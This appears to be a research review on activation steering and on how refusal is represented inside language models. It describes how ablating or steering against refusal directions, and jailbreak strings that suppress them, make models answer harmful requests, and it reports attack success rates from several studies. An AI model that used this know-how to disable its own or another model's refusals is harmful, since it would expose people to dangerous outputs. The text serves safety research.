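# Whether steering a language model's internal directions can bypass its alignment

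## Internal directions, steering and how safety is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it, by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. In between, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every stage. Adding a well-chosen list of numbers to these activations can make the model more flattering, more truthful or more open to correction.

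People who steer a model usually want to change one such trait, or attribute. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and refusal depends on the same activations, so a vector meant to change a model's tone may also change how often it refuses. Alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, covers much more than refusal, but refusals are easy to count and most of the measurements concern them.

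### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running activation of fixed length d, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activation separately. Each of them computes an update from the stream and adds it back:

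h_mid = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives this form for a standard layer, leaving out a rescaling step. The activation at any layer therefore equals the token's starting values plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

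Steering relies on this arithmetic. An inserted vector is added to the sum exactly as a layer's output is, and the later layers compute with the total. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes each head and each MLP neuron as tuned to its own subspaces, or sets of directions, within the stream. Only the part of an inserted vector that lies in a head's input subspaces directly affects that head.

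### Concepts as directions

A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector of length 1. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to such a direction, φ. The projection φ · h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. Adding more of φ to h also shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept.

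How far this hypothesis holds is an open question. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and steering along single directions often works, which supports the view that some concepts are represented as directions. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with limits. Finding one direction that controls a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only one.

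A related idea, superposition, bears more directly on safety. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the idea is right, many concepts must lie along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Slight overlap between unrelated concepts would then be normal. Superposition also remains a hypothesis for large models.

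### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on one set of texts that shows the attribute and another that doesn't, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the attribute) − mean(h without it)

Subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets have in common. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to obtain the refusal direction, a stand-in for the mechanism behind refusals. The method's weakness is that the vector includes every systematic difference between the sets. If the texts in one set are longer or angrier, the vector will partly encode length or anger.

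Contrastive activation addition tries to reduce unwanted differences between the contrasted texts by matching them closely. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two options, A and B, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They ran the model twice on each question, once with each letter appended as the answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference in activation across all pairs. Because the two texts in a pair differ by a single token, most of the unwanted differences cancel out. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

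A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled pairs. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few parts drawn from a very large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list z with many more entries than h, most of them zero, and a matrix D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, penalises using many parts at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction, called a feature, and researchers name it after the texts that activate it most.

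Those names can mislead. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 features related to social bias and politics. Raising a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias from the lowest to the highest usable setting increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%. The texts that activate a feature show where it occurs, but researchers need to test separately what happens when they turn it up.

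The choice of method also changes the side effects of steering. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that compares five ways of finding and applying directions, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer unsupported facts. Of two methods with this target, one also made the model contradict user-supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. A safety effect measured with one vector in one model therefore shouldn't be read as a property of "truthfulness" in general.

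### Adding the vector

Steering itself is one addition. At a chosen layer, and usually at many token positions, the activation h becomes

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the attribute and a negative α away from it. Panickssery and colleagues tried this on seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models. In the larger one, which has 13 billion parameters, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (accepting correction or change by humans) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, hardly moved in the same test and even fell slightly at α = 1, from 0.63 to 0.60. So a vector with the right label doesn't guarantee the effect.

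A vector's effect also depends on the layer. In the smaller model, the vectors worked best around layer 13, and their effect dropped steeply when the researchers added them at about layer 17 or later. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information.

A model can be steered only so strongly before its output gets worse. Panickssery and colleagues found that human readers and a model acting as judge rated the text lower at large values of α. Anthropic tested strengths from −20 to 20 on its own scale and found that scores on a general knowledge test held up between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Any claim about safety must come from tests within such a range, because we can learn little about a model's refusals when it produces nonsense.

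*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that plain addition does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose the projection of the activation on some direction is 2 for one prompt and 8 for another. Adding 5 gives 7 and 13. If the behaviour switches on at about 6, the addition changes the model's answer to the first prompt and has no visible effect on the second. The same value of α can therefore change the model's answers to borderline prompts without affecting ordinary ones. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, plausibly produce many borderline cases.

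### Angles between vectors

To ask whether an attribute and refusal use the same direction, researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for ones that point in opposite directions.

A cosine that would be unremarkable in three dimensions can be unusually large in thousands of dimensions. Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine, as a root mean square, is therefore 1/√d. For d = 4096, a common width for models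 with seven or eight billion parameters, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and values beyond 0.05 are rare. A cosine of −0.2 is almost thirteen times the typical chance value in magnitude.

That baseline makes overlap look somewhat more significant than it is, because it assumes that every direction is equally likely, and a trained model's activations are not spread evenly. Two vectors built from the same question format might share a part that comes from the format alone. A fairer test compares their cosine with the cosines between other vectors made in the same way from unrelated concepts.

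A large cosine also doesn't settle how much a vector will do. Write r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Adding αv moves the activation along r̂ by

α ‖v‖ cos(v, r̂)

With a vector of length 10, a strength of 1.5 and a cosine of −0.2, the push along r̂ is 10 × 1.5 × −0.2 = −3. Whether that matters depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along r̂ in that model at that layer. A long vector can push harder than a short one even if its cosine is closer to zero.

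The formula for taking the shared part out follows from the same quantities:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

The new vector v⊥ is exactly perpendicular to r̂. In the example, the step removes a component of length 2 and leaves a vector of length √(100 − 4), about 9.8, compared with the original 10. The general formula in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) then rescales the result to the original length, so that a weaker overall push can't explain a change in behaviour. Projection removal alters only the steering vector and leaves the model's own use of the refusal direction unchanged.

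### Refusals and how researchers count them

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers then train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, including polite refusals, and applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. Barez and colleagues review arguments that this training suppresses harmful capabilities without deleting them, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back. If that is right, anything that weakens the refusal exposes those capabilities. Phrases such as "I cannot help" usually come at the very start of an answer, so Li and Kasneci kept only the first four tokens of each answer when they trained their method to recognise refusals.

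The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, with or without a jailbreak. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Researchers need both rates because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The safety cost of a steering vector is the rise in attack success rate that it causes as a side effect, compared with the same model without steering.

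Measuring safety requires a way to decide which answers count as harmful. The oldest method searches for stock phrases like "I'm sorry". It takes little compute, but it counts a garbled reply as a successful attack because the reply contains no apology, and strong steering garbles text. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, label each answer safe, jailbroken or non-comprehensible, which kept nonsense out of the count of attacks. Panickssery and colleagues note, however, that a model judge's scores can shift with the wording of its instructions, and they checked a sample by hand.

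The requests themselves mostly come from public collections:

- JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in categories such as harassment, disinformation and privacy violations, along with harmless ones for comparison.
- HarmBench offers a standard procedure for comparing attacks, with its own classifier and a test set that includes 159 "standard behaviours", each a harmful task for the model to refuse.
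- StrongREJECT supplies forbidden questions and an automated judge that grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, so that an empty "yes" scores low.

Li and Kasneci tested for false refusals with 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 250 prompts from XSTest, which is designed to reveal exaggerated refusals, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

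Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Li and Kasneci report a rate of 24.5% for the unsteered model Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over attack scenarios that include several jailbreaks. Siu and colleagues report a rate below 5% for the same model, but they used harmful requests without jailbreaks, drawn from a different collection, and a different judge. Unsteered rates also vary widely between models within one study. In Li and Kasneci's tests, the larger Qwen2.5-14B started at 9.0% and Llama-3.1-8B at 1.5%. Small changes also deserve some caution. With 100 requests, each answer changes the rate by one percentage point, and at a true rate of 20%, chance alone gives a standard error of about four points.

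### What it means to share a mechanism

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for any measured change in one behaviour when they steer another. Siu and colleagues calculate it as the root mean square of the changes across all non-target tests. This measures how much other behaviours changed, but not why. At least three kinds of sharing between behaviours could cause the changes, and each requires different tests and repairs.

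The most direct explanation is overlap: the steering vector and a safety-related direction have a nonzero cosine similarity, so adding one also adds or subtracts some of the other. Overlap is easy to measure, and projecting out the shared component should remove it. If the safety effect then disappears, overlap was the cause. If half of the effect remains, there is another cause, or the refusal direction captured only part of the mechanism.

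Two behaviours can also depend on the same components while their directions stay perpendicular. For example, an attention head might take input from one direction tied to flattery and another tied to the harmfulness of a request. Steering along the flattery direction would change the head's output, and possibly the model's refusals, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero. A researcher has to intervene on the head itself to detect this. Siu and colleagues suggest that the entanglement they measured may have a similar cause, with features in superposition sharing neurons, but they say their experiments don't establish this.

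Finally, representations that are separate at the layer where the vector is added may still interact in later layers. Attention and MLP layers are nonlinear, and Li and colleagues point out that they can produce a component along the refusal direction from a vector that had none. The effects could also interact only at the output, where refusals and answers compete for the first token. A vector that makes a model more likely to start with "Sure" would lower refusals there without changing how earlier layers process harm. Projection removal at the steered layer can't rule out either possibility, so researchers have to follow the activation through the later layers.

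It is also possible that nothing is shared in any of these senses. Adding a large enough vector in any direction may disrupt refusal along with the model's other behavior. Careful studies therefore include a control that adds a random vector of the same length, to measure the effect of disruption alone.

### The question

If a model is steered with a vector for some attribute other than refusal, at a strength where it still writes coherent text, does its attack success rate change more than it would with a random vector of equal length? If so, does the difference come from overlap, from shared components or from effects that converge in later layers?

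Li and colleagues found that steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the attribute and the model. A steering vector should strengthen refusal if it is aligned with the refusal direction and weaken refusal if it opposes that direction, and reversing the sign of α swaps these effects. A lower attack success rate is a real gain in safety only if the false refusal rate doesn't also rise.

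## How refusal is represented inside a model

In 2024 refusal looked like a simple mechanism. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each they found one direction that strongly affected refusal. When they added it to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. When they ablated it, by setting the component of the activations along it to zero, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

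Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusal, and ablating it tests whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. A direction that only accompanies refusal, such as one for a formal tone, should fail at least one of these tests.

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction partly for its effects, which matters for how to interpret it. Taking a difference in means gave them a separate candidate for every layer at each of several token positions, and they kept the one that did best on both tests while changing other behaviour least. They describe the result as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to extract such a direction.

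Ablation hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse.

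Their results also suggested in two ways that this explanation was incomplete. After ablation, the Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of requests when their default system prompt, a set of standing instructions, was in place. It was also unclear whether the direction represented refusal, harm or danger, or something with no simple name.

### A cone of directions

The difference-in-means method computes a vector from how activations differ, then tests its effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and trained it so that adding it to the activations made the model refuse and removing it stopped the model from refusing. The training included a penalty if removing the vector changed the model's answers to harmless requests. They used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5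 and Llama 3 families.

The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions, or better, and had smaller side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without any intervention, 52.8 after ablation of the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 after ablation of the trained one. Averaged over seven models, the drop was 40% smaller with the trained directions. So part of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness came from other information in the difference-in-means vector.

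Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They trained N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0

passes both tests. Such a region is a cone. In two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane, and in three it looks like the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative because −b₁ would push against refusal where b₁ pushes towards it.

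Researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 random vectors from it and testing each vector. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, though the weakest vectors in a cone performed worse as the number of dimensions grew. The decline was smaller in larger Qwen models. A plausible reason is that their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

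When a cone of directions controls refusal, comparing a steering vector with only one of them can miss its effect on refusal. Suppose two orthogonal directions, b₁ and b₂, both control refusal, and a researcher knows only about b₁. A steering vector along −b₂ has a cosine of zero with b₁, so the researcher would report no overlap even though the vector would push the model away from refusing.

### Perpendicular doesn't mean independent

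Two perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, and erase b from an activation h. The component along a stays the same:

a · (h − (b · h)b) = a · h − (b · h)(a · b) = a · h

This holds only at the layer where b is erased. Later layers are nonlinear, so erasing b can change the component along a there.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then erased each direction separately and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful requests. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

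They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if, at every layer considered, erasing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged. Training with a penalty for such changes still produced several refusal directions nearly independent of each other and of the original one. Each controlled refusal much better than a random vector did, although those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of them together had a larger effect than erasing any one, as we'd expect if they belong to different mechanisms.

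It is unclear whether the model itself uses these directions or whether training merely found vectors that happen to work. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text in the prompt can suppress one of them. But they had optimised the text partly for this purpose, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary prompts can do the same. They had also trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. This may have limited how different the directions could become.

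### What safety training adds

Instead of searching for directions that control refusal, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, asked which directions safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and recorded activations before and after. At each layer they fitted a linear map:

h_after ≈ W h_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for.

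The dominant direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter. It predicted refusals well in the later layers, and when Pan and colleagues removed it at layer 25, the fine-tuned model no longer refused. Several smaller directions at layer 14 responded to how a request was framed. One was active on words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and another on mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks.

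These secondary directions fed into the dominant one. Pan and colleagues traced how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 scored 0.517, the direction for fictional framing −0.108, and the one for ChatGPT 0.094. Removing another small direction made the model fail to refuse one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. Refusals also fell when the researchers suppressed most of the secondary directions and left the dominant one unchanged.

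The ordinary refusal direction may be a combination of such parts. None of the first 100 directions from the decomposition had a cosine similarity much above zero with it, but in the early layers the best of them predicted refusal about as accurately as it did.

This method detects only what one round of fine-tuning changed, so it misses anything the model could already do, and the labels for the small directions are based partly on a constructed example. Still, the result suggests one way steering could disturb refusal. A vector for storytelling or role-play might move a secondary direction at one layer and change the dominant one several layers later. Pan and colleagues didn't test steering vectors for other traits.

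### Judging harm and refusing

A model could refuse a request because its activations represent the request as harmful, or because something else makes refusal likely. The difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests can't distinguish these explanations, because the model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, then compared the model's activations on these requests with its activations on requests it had handled correctly. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting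 tokens that close the user's turn.

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harm. A harmful request that the model went on to answer lay near other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt they grouped by behaviour, and the same request lay near those the model accepted. The harmfulness direction, which comes from the first position, had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2, as Zhao and colleagues report. (For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, that is still about six times the typical chance value.)

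Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model thus had to use an agreeable word to report harm and a word that sounds like a refusal to report harmlessness. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it as "No". The refusal direction also produced "No" for harmful requests, although the correct reply was "Certainly". It therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal whatever the request.

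Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined lowered the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. A steering vector could do the same, making the model answer a request that its activations still represent as harmful.

Newer measurements support the view that the harm and refusal directions are largely separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harm direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, with the two averages about five standard deviations apart.

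The harm and refusal signals can still rise and fall together across requests, even though their directions are nearly perpendicular. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Zhao and colleagues' method and scaled the readings by their standard deviation over 10,000 harmless prompts. Refusal readings were 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations for refused requests and 2.5 to 3.1 for answered ones. Harm readings were also higher for refused requests. *HARC* (2026), which also finds separable directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress them before the answer begins. The harm signal is therefore unlikely to survive every successful jailbreak.

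### Many kinds of refusal, one effect

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They built each direction by comparing 32 prompts that called for a refusal with 32 harmless ones.

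In Gemma, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities. By this measure, the categories have distinct but related directions.

Steering Gemma with any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often it refused. Joad and colleagues used a test set of 200 prompts on which each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Adding any one of the directions to Gemma raised refusals to between 92% and 100% for harmful requests and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. The wording of the replies varied with the direction. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, and one derived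 from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

These figures come from strong steering, where the model refuses nearly every prompt, which leaves little room for differences between directions. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on refusal rates in Qwen. They stayed at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones.

To find out why different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they picked the ten features that were active much more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average of those ten also raised refusals in both models, while random features had much weaker effects. Refusal features could closely reconstruct the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. A small set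 of features recurred across categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different combinations of largely the same features.

Adding almost any of these directions is enough to produce refusal, but removing (ablating) one usually leaves the model with other ways to refuse. In Gemma, ablating a direction from a single category undid at most about 14% of the refusals in a shared test pool, while ablating one built from all 11 categories undid 81%.

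Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to steer refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off, both when adding directions and when ablating them. They count an answer as a success only if it is coherent. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 contrasting examples for each type of refusal and three extraction methods.

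One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. More directions added little, and different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits with the cones. But even five directions didn't reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Ablation barely reduced these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced them but also made the text less coherent.

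The two cases also differ in how the directions were found. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, and the general ones from prompts followed by complete written answers. A model that refuses because of an instruction may also be using its general ability to follow instructions, which a few refusal directions probably wouldn't capture. The safest reading is that one direction controls refusals of harmful requests, but that this doesn't hold for every kind of refusal. Refusals for lack of knowledge could work in yet another way.

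### How the effect travels through the layers

A direction describes the residual stream at one point, so it doesn't show which parts of the network turn an added vector into a refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced those parts in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B in *What Drives Representation Steering?*

Researchers treated each model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They ran the model with and without a refusal vector and estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in the next token. Then they steered the model again, letting only about 8% to 11% of the edges respond and holding the rest at their unsteered values. This subset, called a circuit, was enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while the remaining edges alone recovered almost none.

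One study of Gemma and Llama compared steering vectors made in three ways: a difference in means, training on example answers, and training on preferences between answers. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

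So two vectors can act through nearly the same components even when their cosine similarity is only modest. But all three vectors were made to control refusal. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether a vector for flattery or tone also uses this circuit.

They also tested two parts of an attention head separately. One computes the attention scores, which determine how much each earlier token counts, and the other computes the values, the information the head copies from those tokens. Holding all attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average. Holding the values fixed reduced it by 64%, and blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by about 45%. Within attention heads, a refusal vector therefore acts mainly by changing the values.

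Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak, an optimised string of text added to the prompt, that suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. The attention heads that normally contributed most to this direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added text. This result comes from one string in one model, but it suggests that a jailbreak and a steering vector can weaken refusal at different steps, and that their effects might add up.

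Refusal directions also appear in models that don't rely on attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which carry information between tokens through a running internal state. They matched the activations of two models with a rotation, which can't stretch or bend the space. A harm classifier trained on one model then worked on the other nearly as well as that model's own classifier. When they held out the hardest category of prompts, the transferred classifier scored 0.75 and the model's own scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also transferred refusal directions between models, using a more flexible linear map. Ablating a transferred direction weakened refusal in the target model far more than ablating a random one.

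They found that a direction estimated from a layer's new output, before it joined the residual stream, controlled refusal, while one estimated from the summed stream made the text degenerate. The same happened in the two transformers they steered, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which is hard to reconcile with other researchers' success using directions from the summed stream. At the least, cosines with "the refusal direction" in two different papers may be based on different vectors.

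### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the refusal signal can change over many more tokens. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked this signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation how likely the model is to refuse. They trained the probe on 256 examples, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out ones.

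In several poorly aligned models, including versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the refusal score for harmful requests rose during the thinking and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned relatives of the same models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the thinking just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The fall was steeper in deeper layers. Cutting the thinking short made the fall smaller and refusals more frequent.

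Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads whose output at those tokens lowered the score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. So in these models, the failure occurred at least partly in the step from thinking to answering.

It is less clear what the plateau measures. The refused examples used to train the probe came from a collection of harmful requests and the answered ones from ordinary conversations, so a probe that detected harm would also have scored well. The probe was also trained on activations from the final token but applied throughout the thinking. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, the plateau could partly reflect a judgement of harm, with the model choosing whether to refuse only at the end. Either way, a steering vector that acts on those last few tokens could matter more than its average effect over the whole chain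 of thought suggests.

### What remains of the single direction

There is good evidence that manipulating one well-chosen direction in an open chat model can turn refusals of harmful requests on and largely off. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 13 models, and Wang and colleagues confirmed it in two others with a stricter test. All of these models have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest current systems.

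A single direction does not fully describe refusal. Many directions give similar control over it, and some of them are nearly independent of each other. The usual refusal direction mixes several components and differs from the direction for harm. Other kinds of refusal depend partly on something other than this direction.

A steering vector with a large component along a direction that controls refusal should change refusal too. A cosine near zero between the two is much weaker evidence that refusal will be unaffected, because the vector may point along another direction in the cone, act through the same circuit, or affect refusal several layers later. For the same reasons, removing one direction from the vector may only partly remove its effect on refusal.

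## Steering vectors that overlap with the refusal direction

A steering vector that points partly against the refusal direction weakens the refusal signal as a side effect. This can turn a refusal into an answer, as a made-up model with two numbers per activation shows.

Let the refusal direction be r̂ = (1, 0), so that the first coordinate of an activation is its refusal signal, and suppose the model refuses whenever that coordinate exceeds 1.5. A harmful request produces the activation h = (2, 1), and the model refuses. Now add a vector for some attribute, v = (−0.3, 0.95), at strength 2:

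h' = (2, 1) + 2 × (−0.3, 0.95) = (1.4, 2.9)

The second coordinate, which carries the attribute, has nearly tripled. But the first has fallen below 1.5, so the model answers the request, even though the cosine similarity between v and r̂ is only about −0.3. Removing the part of v that lies along r̂ leaves v⊥ = (0, 0.95). Adding v⊥ at strength 2 gives (2, 2.9), so the attribute is as strong as it was with v, but the model still refuses.

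Steering at strength 2 changes the model's response from refusal to compliance only for requests that start between 1.5 and 2.1. If a jailbreak moves many harmful requests into that range, the same steering vector will make the model comply with far more of them. The vector would also prevent some false refusals, because a harmless request that starts at 1.8 would fall to 1.2. Reversing the sign of the strength would make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

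Real models have several directions that control refusal, and later layers can change the signal, so experiments are needed to test how accurate this simple account is.

### Why the directions might overlap

Superposition is one explanation for the overlap, because a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must use some overlapping directions. But this crowding alone should produce mostly small overlaps, and some of the measured ones are fairly large. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B with steering vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and distress). The cosine for conscientiousness, averaged over 17 layers, was −0.164, more than ten times the typical chance value for this model in magnitude. That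 chance value is somewhat too low, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides crowding contributes to the overlap.

Research on individual neurons from late 2026 also makes arbitrary crowding a less convincing explanation. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons, the units inside an MLP layer, as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong, at least for the image model that had supplied much of the evidence. Cammarata attributes the apparent mixtures in that model to architectural problems and weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative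 activations separately, about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

Other groups have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B does add the name John for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but on different occasions.

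Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this simplifies the whole network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse and predictable units. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that their sparsity figures come from one model and extends the test to 23 open models. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

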